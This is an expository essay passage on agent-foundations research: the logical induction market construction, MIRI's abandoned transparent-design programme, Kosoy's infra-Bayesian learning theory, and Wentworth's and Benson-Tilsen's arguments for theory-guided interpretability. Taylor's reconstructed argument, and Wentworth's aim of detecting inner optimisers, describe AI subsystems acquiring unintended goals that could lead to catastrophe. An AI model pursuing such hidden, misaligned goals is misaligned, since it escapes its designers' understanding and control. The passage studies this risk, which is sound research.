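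Traders must meet two conditions. The first is efficiency: the program that writes the rule for day *n* must finish within a number of steps given by some polynomial in *n*, such as 5*n*³. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mostly for mathematical convenience, and a stricter limit would produce a less capable inductor that could run faster. The second is continuity: the number of shares must change without sudden jumps as prices change, and the rule must be a formula built from prices and fractions by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division restricted so that it never divides by zero. The algorithm depends on this second condition, as explained below.

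### Plausible worlds and the criterion

To tell whether a trader is winning, one has to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues do this using worlds, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day *n* if it labels everything in *D*ₙ true and respects the meanings of logical connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". For instance, a plausible world that labels "*A* and *B*" true also labels *A* true and *B* true.

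This is a much weaker requirement than consistency with arithmetic. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both 7 and 8 can remain plausible until the deductive process produces a sentence that rules it out. The requirement is weak so that a program can check it. For a finite set of sentences, a program can try every combination of true and false, but no program can determine in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with arithmetic.

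A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world, where shares it has sold count as debts. Its plausible net worths are all the values this can take, over every day and every world that is plausible on that day:

$$\left\{\,W(T_1+T_2+\dots+T_n)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\ \text{plausible on day } n\,\right\}$$

A trader exploits the market if its plausible losses never exceed some fixed sum but its plausible gains have no limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

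Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence is proved on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has paid 4.50 dollars, all of which it has lost in plausible worlds where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth a dollar. The trader's net worth is 5 dollars on day 10 and 50 dollars on day 100, and it keeps growing without limit. The trader exploits the market because its gains are unbounded while its worst plausible loss was 4.50 dollars.

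The lower bound excludes traders that profit by continually raising their stakes. A trader might buy 10 shares of a sentence when the price is low and sell them when it is high, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. It makes a profit each time, but the amount it could plausibly lose also grows without limit, so this doesn't count as exploitation.

A trader can exploit a market without ever buying a sentence that gets proved. Suppose "*A* or *B*" is provable, though neither *A* nor *B* is. A trader buys ten shares of *A* at 20 cents and ten of *B* at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once "*A* or *B*" has been proved, at least one of *A* and *B* is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. A trader that could keep making this purchase would exploit the market.

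### A sentence and its negation

Suppose a market prices a sentence *S* at 0.60 and its negation, ¬*S*, at 0.55. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.15 dollars. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes one dollar and keeps 15 cents. If the prices stay the same and the trader does this every day, it gains 0.15 × *n* dollars after *n* days without risking a loss. This counts as exploitation, so a logical inductor cannot keep these prices forever.

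Nor can it avoid the problem by moving its prices around. Let δₙ be the amount by which the two prices add up to more than 1 on day *n*:

$$\delta_n=P_n(S)+P_n(\neg S)-1$$

A more flexible trader sells δₙ shares of each sentence, or buys if δₙ is negative. It makes |δₙ| dollars per pair of shares, so it gains δₙ² dollars that day and never loses money. When the prices add up to 1.15, it sells 0.15 of a share of each and makes 2.25 cents. When they add up to 0.95, it buys 0.05 of a share of each and makes a quarter of a cent. If the sum differed from 1 by more than some fixed amount ε on infinitely many days, the trader would gain more than ε² each time, and its net worth would grow without limit. In a logical inductor, therefore, the sum of the two prices must converge to 1.

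The criterion sets no deadline for this. A market whose prices added up to 1.15 for the first thousand days would lose $22.50 to this trader, but it could still be a logical inductor if its prices improved afterwards.

This trader makes money without assessing whether *S* is true or what it means. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, on which AIXI is based, every program in the mixture instead makes its own predictions about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this difference as one of the keys to their approach. A trader receives the prices that result from all the trades and only has to find one error in them, so very simple traders can each contribute a small piece of logical knowledge.

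*Market Logic I*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the result doesn't support the ordinary laws of probability, because they follow from classical logic built into the theory and not just from a refusal to be exploited. According to the post, an earlier draft of the theory included an explicit rule that let a trader exchange a share of *S* and a share of ¬*S* for a dollar. If *S* cost 50 cents and ¬*S* cost 45, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and make a profit of 5 cents. The published version has no such rule, but it still builds in classical logic by allowing bets on every logical combination of sentences. Sam Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false, and in that version the two prices need not sum to 1. The objection seems right, because the arbitrage works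 only if every plausible world makes exactly one of *S* and ¬*S* true, which is part of the definition of a plausible world. The criterion extends classical coherence to reasoners with limited time, but doesn't independently justify it.

### Combining all the traders into one

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any deductive process, there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. This isn't obvious, because the market has to withstand infinitely many efficient traders. They proved it by constructing an algorithm called LIA, which merges the traders into a single trader and then sets prices that this trader cannot beat.

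The algorithm first needs a list of all the efficient traders. No general test can determine whether a program is efficient, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day *n* it runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid trading rule by then, that trader makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others.

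A subroutine called Budgeter limits each trader's losses. Given a budget of *b* dollars, it calculates how much money the trader has left in each plausible world and how much the day's trade could lose there. If the trade could lose more than the trader has left, Budgeter shrinks it until the trader can afford it in every plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of 2 dollars has already lost 1.50 in some world, and its next trade would lose another 2 dollars there. The trader has 50 cents left, so Budgeter cuts the trade to a quarter of its size. If the uncut trades would ever have brought the trader's net worth down to −*b* or lower in a plausible world, Budgeter blocks all its later trades.

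Budgeter does not change a trader whose losses would never reach *b*. An exploiting trader's losses are bounded by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave it unchanged. The construction therefore depends on the lower bound in the criterion's definition.

TradingFirm then adds the budgeted traders together. Trader number *k* joins on day *k*, and because nobody can tell in advance how large a budget it needs, the firm includes a copy of it for every whole-number budget. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has its trades multiplied by 2^(−*k*−*b*):

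$$\text{TradingFirm}_n=\sum_{k\le n}\ \sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\;B_n^{k,b}$$

Here $B_n^{k,b}$ is the trade that Budgeter allows trader *k* on day *n* with a budget of *b*. The inner sum has infinitely many terms, but the program can calculate an upper limit on what each trader could have lost so far. Copies of a trader with budgets above that limit all make the same trades, so the program can add them up in one step.

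The weights limit the firm's total loss to 2 dollars in any plausible world, because each copy can lose at most *b* dollars before weighting, and the sum of *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) over all traders and budgets is 2. Every weight is also positive, so if a trader exploits the market, the firm does too. Suppose the trader that sells one share each of *S* and ¬*S* is tenth on the list. It never loses money, so a budget of one dollar is enough, and the copy with that budget has a weight of 2⁻¹¹, or 1/2,048. If the prices stayed at 0.60 and 0.55, the weighted copy would need about 27,300 days to earn the 2 dollars that the other traders might lose. After that the firm would be ahead, and its winnings would grow without limit.

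The problem of withstanding infinitely many traders has now become the problem of withstanding one.

### Finding prices the combined trader cannot beat

MarketMaker, the last subroutine, sets the prices. Before choosing them, it receives TradingFirm's complete trading rule for the day. The rule is a formula, so MarketMaker can calculate what the firm would buy and sell at any prices. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, the firm can then gain less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is one dollar.

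With only one sentence, a suitable price always exists. Suppose the firm buys shares when the price is 0 and sells them when it is 1. The quantity it buys changes continuously with the price, from positive to negative, so at some price in between the firm doesn't trade. If the firm still buys at a price of 1, then 1 is a suitable price, because nobody can profit by paying a dollar for something worth at most a dollar. If the firm sells at a price of 0, then 0 is suitable, because the firm receives nothing for its shares and can't profit.

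With many sentences, how much the firm buys of one may depend on the prices of all the others, and a more powerful argument is needed. Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that takes any list of prices and adds to each one the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, without letting it go below 0 or above 1:

$$\text{new price of }S=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \text{old price of }S+\text{shares of }S\text{ bought})\big)$$

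Adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but it shows that suitable prices exist. If *m* sentences are involved, a list of their prices is a point in an *m*-dimensional cube, and the adjustment maps the cube to itself. This map is continuous because the trading rules are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself has at least one fixed point, which here is a list of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, for each sentence, the firm must be trading nothing, buying at a price of 1, or selling at a price of 0. None of these can make a profit in any world.

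The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but repeating the adjustment may not find one, as the flexible trader from the previous example shows. At prices of 0.60 and 0.55, it sells 0.15 of a share of each, so the adjustment gives 0.45 and 0.40. At those prices it buys 0.15 of each, so the adjustment returns to 0.60 and 0.55. Repeating it would therefore alternate between these two pairs forever. The fixed points are all the pairs of prices that add up to 1.

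A second trader narrows down the possible prices. Suppose it values *S* at 0.70 and buys 0.70 − *p* shares when the price of *S* is *p*. The combined trades now cancel only when *S* is priced at 0.70 and ¬*S* at 0.30. Together the traders determine both prices, even though the second assigns a value only to *S* and the first assigns no value to either sentence.

Suppose a third trader values ¬*S* at 0.40 and trades in the same way. If all three have equal weight, the prices settle at about 0.667 and 0.367, which add up to 1.033. The combined trades still cancel, but the first trader gains about a tenth of a cent a day from the other two. If this continues, at least one of them must eventually use up its budget. Copies with larger budgets last longer, but they have smaller weights, so bad strategies lose influence on prices over time.

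New proofs affect this process through Budgeter. When *S* joins the list of proved sentences, worlds where *S* is false are no longer plausible. Traders that bought *S* no longer risk losing their stake, so they can make larger trades. Traders that sold it have permanently used up part of their budgets.

### Why the trading rules have to be continuous

Without continuity, there may be no suitable prices. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that says its own price is below 50 cents today. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are worth a dollar; otherwise, it is false and they are worthless. A trader that buys one share whenever the price is below 50 cents, and sells one otherwise, therefore makes a profit whatever the price.

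A continuous trader can only approximate this rule. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and shift steadily from buying to selling in between. It makes no trade at 50 cents, so MarketMaker can choose that price. In effect, traders can respond to prices with only limited precision.

This resembles the way reflective oracles avoid paradox, by answering at random when a probability is exactly on the borderline. *Market Logic I* describes a closely related option, which replaces Brouwer's theorem with a generalisation by Shizuo Kakutani. Traders can then switch abruptly from buying below a threshold to selling above it, as long as the rules allow them to do anything in between at the threshold itself. Either way, without some flexibility at the borderline, a market that prices sentences about its own prices might have no stable price.

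### Why a computer can do all this

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and the exact prices may not be fractions that a program can write down, so MarketMaker allows the firm a gain of up to 2⁻ⁿ instead of zero. By continuity, prices close enough to a fixed point keep the gain below that limit, and some of those prices are fractions. MarketMaker can therefore go through the finite lists of fractional prices one by one until it finds one that works.

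It can also check each list in a finite time, because the day's trading rule mentions only finitely many sentences, and *m* sentences have at most 2^*m* combinations of true and false. With three sentences, MarketMaker calculates the firm's gain in at most eight cases. Sentences that the firm doesn't trade get a price of 0 for now. The search always ends because the theorem guarantees that a suitable list exists. It can take an enormous amount of time, far more than any of the traders has.

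The proof that LIA is a logical inductor is by contradiction. Suppose some efficient trader exploited its prices. A copy of that trader with a large enough budget would exploit them too, and so would TradingFirm, which includes that copy's trades with positive weight. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gains below one dollar, so the firm cannot exploit the prices, and neither can any efficient trader.

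The market construction may also be more general than this one algorithm. The post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues in the opposite direction, from unexploitable prices to a market that would produce them. For a given trader, it introduces a second trader that always makes the opposite trades, so that the two cancel. The second trader could go broke only if the first made unlimited gains, which is impossible if nobody can exploit the prices, so it can keep balancing the first trader's bets forever.

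LIA's individual beliefs are still hard to explain. A price of 0.7 is the solution to a balancing problem involving a growing number of programs, most of which have nothing to do with the sentence being priced. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that LIA's belief updates are not very transparent, and they leave open whether someone could find a more principled account of individual ones.

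## The case for systems made transparent by design

The researchers behind this kind of theory wanted AI systems that people could understand, but LIA is opaque, which raises the question of what the theory is for. Rice and Manheim sorted supporters' answers into four arguments for highly reliable agent design.

### Four ways theory might help

The most modest argument, incidental utility, is that the research has some value for AI safety. Wei Dai has argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI system with a flawed decision procedure might fail. He didn't claim that decision theory matters more than other safety research, and he has said that one reason he stopped working on it was the risk of making AI more capable.

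The other three arguments make the much stronger claim that this is the most important kind of safety research and that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it. The deconfusion argument is that people first have to stop being confused about what minds and agents are. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under Nate Soares's name, uses infinity as an example. A ten-year-old may wonder what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and the best mathematicians of 1700 could not have given a much better answer. A student today can learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out. On this argument, a theory doesn't have to be exact to be useful. MIRI counted logical induction as a success of this kind because it offers a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics.

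The remaining arguments, precise specification and prediction, match Demski's two uses for a theory of agency: building one system that people understand, and predicting what any system will do. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to attribute that argument to them. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, does pursue prediction.

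A result can therefore meet one of these standards and fail another. The case for transparent design depends mainly on precise specification, because clearer concepts alone aren't enough to build a system from.

### Taylor's reconstruction of the argument

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, tried to write down the reasoning behind MIRI's programme after talking with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt. She distinguished two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning is reasoning that the system's designers understand, usually because they wrote the algorithm. Subsystem reasoning is reasoning that the top level produces but whose workings the designers do not understand.

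At the top level, the Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves, plays practice games against itself, and gradually adjusts its neural network's weights. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the network computes when it proposes a move, which may include some prediction of where the move leads. More surprisingly, a predictor based on Solomonoff's theory might also contain subsystem reasoning. Its designers would understand the rule for weighting programs, but with enough computing power, the programs that come to dominate its predictions might contain reasoners with their own aims.

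Taylor's argument concerns "consequentialist" reasoning, or choosing actions by predicting their consequences. People reason this way when they make multi-year plans or work out how to write a program. The argument also concerns "pivotal acts", acts large enough to settle whether the arrival of advanced AI goes well or badly. It has five steps.

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
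2. If AI development continues on its default path, this reasoning will not take place at the top level.
3. It will therefore take place in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Such a subsystem will come with a goal that is in effect random, and so not aligned with human interests.
5. The default path therefore leads to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and to catastrophe.

Taylor supported the second step mainly by arguing that nobody has a theory of good reasoning even in principle, and that theory usually lags behind practice. She had some doubt, though, because engineers might pick up enough practical understanding as they go. Search algorithms like AlphaGo's already dealt with a small part of logical uncertainty without a formal theory and without causing trouble.

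MIRI's proposed solution was to use theory to find a simple core of good reasoning and have developers build AI around it. Taylor admitted that nobody had clearly shown why topics such as decision theory were the right place to look for this core. Even if they were, designers would still have to direct the reasoning at the right objective.

Soares replied that he did think good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, but that he wasn't assuming developers need to know it to build capable AI. He thought people who understood it would be better able to design systems in which the important reasoning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He worried that developers could get highly capable reasoning without understanding it, and that systems built this way would be much harder to align. He would have worried less if capable AI required that understanding.

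Cotton-Barratt was most sceptical of the first step. He expected that the first systems capable of pivotal acts would reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo considers moves on a board but has no conception of the physical world. He had no firm view on the second step and was torn on the fourth, since a training process that selects for good performance might also narrow down the goal. Taylor replied that systems with very different final goals would take similar intermediate steps, so selection might not narrow the goal much. On the last step, Cotton-Barratt thought catastrophe was likely with extremely powerful systems but less likely with modestly powerful ones. He also suggested that acts that make the world safer might become possible before acts that destroy it.

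Language models now cover a far wider range of subjects than AlphaGo, which weakens the doubt about the first step. No programmer wrote out their reasoning, which supports the second. The fourth step is harder to assess because it concerns the goals that training produces, and researchers need evidence from trained networks to settle it. Soares's alternative also depends on good reasoning having a short description. Another participant in the discussion expected capable subsystems to be a "pile of hacks" with no simple and complete description. If so, theorists may have no compact design to discover.

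### MIRI's attempt and its end

In its 2018 update, MIRI said it had been looking since 2017 for new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". It wanted them to replace gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, and to be as broadly applicable. MIRI believed that a general AI built on principles like today's would remain too opaque to align, even if researchers made it much more robust.

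The programme involved writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test theoretical ideas. MIRI wasn't trying to match machine learning in efficiency or ease of use. Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda. But MIRI kept the technical details private by default, so outsiders had little to evaluate.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI stopped partly because progress seemed too slow given how soon general AI might arrive. Soares and some others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory. The failure therefore counts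 against the programme's chances of succeeding in time, but it doesn't show that transparent foundations are impossible.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed quickly enough unless governments gave the field more time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about AI than MIRI expected. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a note to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the longer run and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for regulation.

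The agent foundations team remained at MIRI after the January update. A few months later, MIRI announced in a newsletter that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered redirecting the team or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

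### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and former research associate at MIRI, still pursues a version of the original plan. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out her aim of a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which would let people prove that an AI system is aligned under clearly stated assumptions. She wants the theory to be complete because she thinks any aspect of agency that nobody understands is a problem whether or not an AI system has it. A system that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous AI. If the system has it, its makers don't know how it works, and the system is probably misaligned because alignment is a small target.

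Like MIRI's agenda, Kosoy's begins with AIXI. AIXI does as well as possible on average over all the environments it considers, but that doesn't guarantee it will do well in any particular one. In learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how quickly learners improve, researchers usually look for a guarantee that covers every environment in some class. For a realistic agent, the guarantee also has to hold without realizability. Classical theory has fairly good answers to this problem for learners that only predict, but far fewer for learners that act.

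Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is her main answer. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set *C* of distributions, and the agent judges each policy π by its expected utility under whichever member of the set is worst for it:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[U\mid\pi]$$

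Kosoy describes this as a game against an opponent called Murphy, who picks the distribution μ after seeing the policy. The sets are convex, meaning they include every mixture of their members. Philosophers and statisticians had studied such sets long before. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the name "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi and notes that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

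The learner in the earlier example kept switching between two false hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead hold the single hypothesis that the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. This is true, so the agent has no reason to keep switching. It values a ticket that pays a dollar on heads at 40 cents, the ticket's expected value in the worst case, and it values a ticket that pays a dollar on tails the same way. It would rather have 45 cents in cash than either ticket alone, though it values the two tickets together at exactly a dollar.

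On the podcast AXRP, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that the agent doesn't average over the set because any average would turn it back into an ordinary Bayesian belief. The guarantees would then cover only environments that match something in the agent's prior, which is the limitation she wants to remove.

### Incomplete hypotheses about other agents

Worst-case reasoning also offers a way around the grain-of-truth problem, in which agents that try to model each other completely cannot include each other among their hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a hypothesis that describes only part of its opponent's behaviour. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all opponents that fit the description, including those far too complicated for the agent to simulate.

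Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors has learned only that her opponent plays rock with probability at least 0.6 in every round, whatever has happened before. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If she always plays paper, she gains at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average, even if the opponent plays scissors whenever he doesn't play rock. Under the worst-case rule, she instead plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which guarantees an average of about 0.27. She can rely on that figure without knowing how her opponent chooses his other moves, even if he chooses them by modelling her strategy.

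Reflective oracles also let agents reason about each other, but Kosoy objects that all the agents have to use the same oracle, as if somebody had coordinated their designs. Infra-Bayesian agents wouldn't need a shared oracle, but they do need a hypothesis that is both true of the opponent and informative enough to act on. A player would learn nothing from a hypothesis that allowed every possible opponent. The approach is still unfinished. In a funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says her group is currently trying several ways to use infra-Bayesianism to avoid the grain-of-truth problem.

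### What the theory guarantees so far

The guarantee Kosoy wants is a limit on regret, which is how far an agent's total reward falls short of a benchmark. The simplest setting is a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms to pull and learns from the results. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, each arm *a* has an unknown credal set $C_a$, and an adversary chooses a distribution from it in every round. With *r* for the reward, the regret after *T* rounds is

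$$\text{Regret}(T)=T\,\max_a\min_{\mu\in C_a}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}[r_1+\dots+r_T]$$

For example, suppose the adversary can set one arm's average reward anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, and another's anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. The second arm has the better worst case, so the benchmark is 0.5 per round. An agent with an expected total reward of 480 over 1,000 rounds has a regret of 20. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's average reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the benchmark or exceeds it. But the benchmark is easy to meet. Even if the first arm gave a reward of 0.9 in every round, an agent that always chose the second would have no regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* acknowledges that competing with the worst case is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

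Kosoy gave an algorithm for certain kinds of hypotheses and proved an upper limit on its regret. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also covers problems in which actions affect later situations. In one family of these problems, each hypothesis includes one recommended action for each situation. It predicts only that the reward for that action, plus a score for the next situation, will average at least a certain amount, and it predicts nothing about other actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage for agents designed on these principles, but it judges them by the worst-case standard they are built to meet.

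A theory of general agents needs much more than this. One obstacle is traps, or actions that cannot be undone. Suppose that in one possible world pressing the left button gives a reward of −1 forever and pressing the right button gives +1 forever, and in another world the rewards are swapped. No agent can be sure of learning which world it is in before it makes an irreversible choice, so no algorithm can have low regret in both. Kosoy also wants hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for a computer to use. She wrote in 2023 that most of the work was still ahead, although nothing so far had cast doubt on the whole project. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, had two members when she sought money for a third, and that appeal raised nothing.

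### Deployed systems were not built this way

The main difficulty for the case for transparent design is that companies have already built their AI systems by other methods. In Taylor's terms, the top-level reasoning of a chatbot consists of its training procedure and the rules for producing text from its predictions. Almost everything people want explained, such as how it solves a problem or whether it is pursuing a goal, is subsystem reasoning. Advocates of transparent design can say they warned about this, but a theory for building a different kind of system is not a method for reading the weights of an existing one.

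Developers would also have to choose the transparent design, and they have little reason to do so if it is slower or less capable. Critics of the programme doubt that it could produce anything practical in time. An international halt to AI development, which MIRI now advocates, would remove much of the time pressure. When MIRI announced the team's departure, a commenter asked why it wouldn't sponsor research that a halt would give people time to finish. A MIRI employee replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it did more good than harm.

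Kosoy considers it plausible that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, already learn in roughly the way her theory is meant to describe. If so, a mathematical account of deep learning could supply part of that theory, though she gives this work a lower priority. Marcus Ogren, her husband, suggested in a comment on her 2023 overview that pieces of the theory could help other alignment researchers even if nobody completes it. He thought this would be much less valuable than a provably aligned AI but far more likely.

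Kosoy has also described a fallback in which researchers prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and then argue less formally that a practical one resembles it. Her precedent is Q-learning, a method by which an agent learns the value of its actions from experience. Mathematicians have proved that the basic version converges on the correct values. Engineers designed deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, by analogy with the basic version, but it has no such known guarantee. To make this kind of argument for a deployed network, researchers would have to examine the network to find out how closely it resembles the idealised algorithm.

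## The case for theory as a guide to reading networks

Theorists also argue that their work is useful even if nobody builds a system from it. They say the everyday notions of belief, goal and plan are too vague to test, so someone has to define them before a measurement can show that a network has beliefs, goals or plans.

### Why a measurement needs a definition

Suppose a network steers a simulated robot that usually ends up at its charger, and a researcher trains a probe that predicts the charger's position from the network's activations almost perfectly. This result wouldn't show that reaching the charger is the robot's goal, because the network would also need the charger's position to avoid bumping into it.

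She could define a goal more strictly, as a stored position that the robot heads for even after someone changes it. She could then test for one by overwriting the position in the activations and seeing where the robot goes. A network that only follows the rule "turn towards the stored position" would pass this test too, although it would get stuck behind the first wall. If she is worried about AI systems that find ways around obstacles, she needs a definition that excludes such a network, and a different experiment.

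John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) connects this problem with Goodhart's law. A rough definition of a goal may work in ordinary cases but fail when a powerful system optimises for something that only resembles the goal. Wentworth wants mathematical definitions that hold up under such optimisation, and he calls them "True Names".

His example is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers make sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an eavesdropper extracts information anyway by using more complicated statistics. To see how this can happen, suppose the internal signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is *Y* = *X*². The average of *X* is 0, and so is the average of *XY*, so the correlation is zero. But whenever the leak is 0, the eavesdropper knows that the internal signal is 0. The right quantity for the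 designers to check is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between the two signals here is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, the signals would be independent, and an eavesdropper could learn nothing about one from the other.

Simple probes have the same weakness as correlation. If an activation takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, a linear probe trained to detect zeros is right at most two thirds of the time, no better than always answering "not zero". A researcher who relied on the probe would wrongly conclude that the information was missing.

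Mutual information isn't the right definition for every purpose, though. If a network's first layer preserves its whole input, its activations have as much mutual information with a sentence's tense as the sentence does, whether or not the network ever uses the tense. An interpretability researcher therefore can't determine from mutual information what a network uses, even though it is the right definition for protecting a secret.

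Wentworth thinks that with True Names for optimisers and goals, people could inspect a trained system for an inner optimiser whose goal differs from the intended one. He also wants True Names for world models, abstraction and counterfactuals. He requires researchers to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies a proposed definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

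### The alien computer

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers who developed logical induction, argues for a similar conclusion in *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations* (2024). In his example, an explorer finds a working alien computer and can watch its memory, but she doesn't know what the contents mean. The computer's program uses a hash table, and she has never heard of one.

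A hash table stores each item at a location calculated from its name, so a program can find the item without searching through the rest. Suppose a table has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and the program adds up the letters of a name (A = 1, B = 2 and so on), divides the total by 8 and keeps the remainder. Ann adds up to 29, so she goes in slot 5. Bob adds up to 19 and goes in slot 3. Dan also adds up to 19, but slot 3 is full, so the program puts him in the next free one, slot 4. Eve adds up to 32 and goes in slot 0. To find Dan later, the program calculates 3, finds Bob there, and looks in slot 4.

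Many programs vary the calculation each time they start. If this one counts the last letter twice, Ann moves to slot 3, Bob to slot 5 and Dan to slot 1. Eve now collides with Bob and ends up in slot 6.

Without the concept of a hash table, the explorer could still discover that the memory contains blocks of equal length, that the same four patterns come back after every restart, and that some cells change after a signal arrives on a wire. She might notice that Dan was next to Bob in the first run and look for a relationship between them, but the only one is that their letters add up to the same number. If she knew about hash tables, she would ask whether the program can calculate an item's location from its name, and she could test this by changing one name at a time.

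Benson-Tilsen's explorer might train a model that predicts the next state of the memory perfectly. He argues that this would not be enough for understanding, because she still might not be able to build a hash table herself, recognise one that worked differently, or explain the idea to someone in a few paragraphs. Similarly, a detailed physical simulation of a calculator could predict every number on its display without giving anyone the concept of addition.

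Benson-Tilsen recommends that the explorer leave the alien machine alone for a while and try to make an ordinary computer very useful for some large enterprise. She would soon want to avoid repeating a slow calculation on items she had already processed, and might invent the hash table to do so. She could then recognise it in the alien machine. For understanding minds, he recommends that researchers study and deliberately vary their own thinking.

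He acknowledges an exception: the explorer could run an automated search such as gradient descent and get a useful program without understanding how it works. AI companies are in roughly this position. The advice also assumes that the alien programmers faced the same problems as the explorer and solved them in the same way. This is plausible for two computers that both have to look things up quickly, but less certain for a human mind and a trained network. Introspection could give researchers a good theory of human thought that doesn't apply to the network.

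### Programs that find data structures in memory

Computer scientists face a practical version of the koan when they analyse software without its source code. Programmers name the parts of a program, but the finished version often omits those names. Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos (2011), in *Howard*, wrote that reverse engineering is "exceedingly hard" without knowing a program's data structures. They built a tool that recovers many of these structures anyway.

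Some tools start from the relevant concepts. *MemPick*, by Haller, Slowinska and Bos, tracks how the links between objects in memory change while a program runs to recognise common structures such as linked lists, in which each item records where the next one is. This works because Haller and colleagues already knew about linked lists.

A tool called Laika needs less prior knowledge. In *Digging For Data Structures*, Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues assumed that a program's memory consists of many copies of a small number of templates, and used a statistical learning method to find both the templates and the copies. This suggests that the explorer could get further than the koan implies by starting from a very general assumption. But the assumption came from knowing how human programmers organise their work, and finding a repeated template does not explain what it is for. All three tools analyse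 conventional programs, whereas no programmer arranged the contents of a trained network in a conventional way.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that theory supplies hypotheses for interpretability researchers to test. Wentworth gives an example in his latest annual update, *The Plan* (2025). The molecules of a gas in a box collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion grows until almost all information about the starting conditions is useless. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. This is a fact about the gas, so it should hold for any observer, including an alien or a neural network. A researcher who trained a network to predict gases would therefore have a reason to look for the energy in its activations before examining them.

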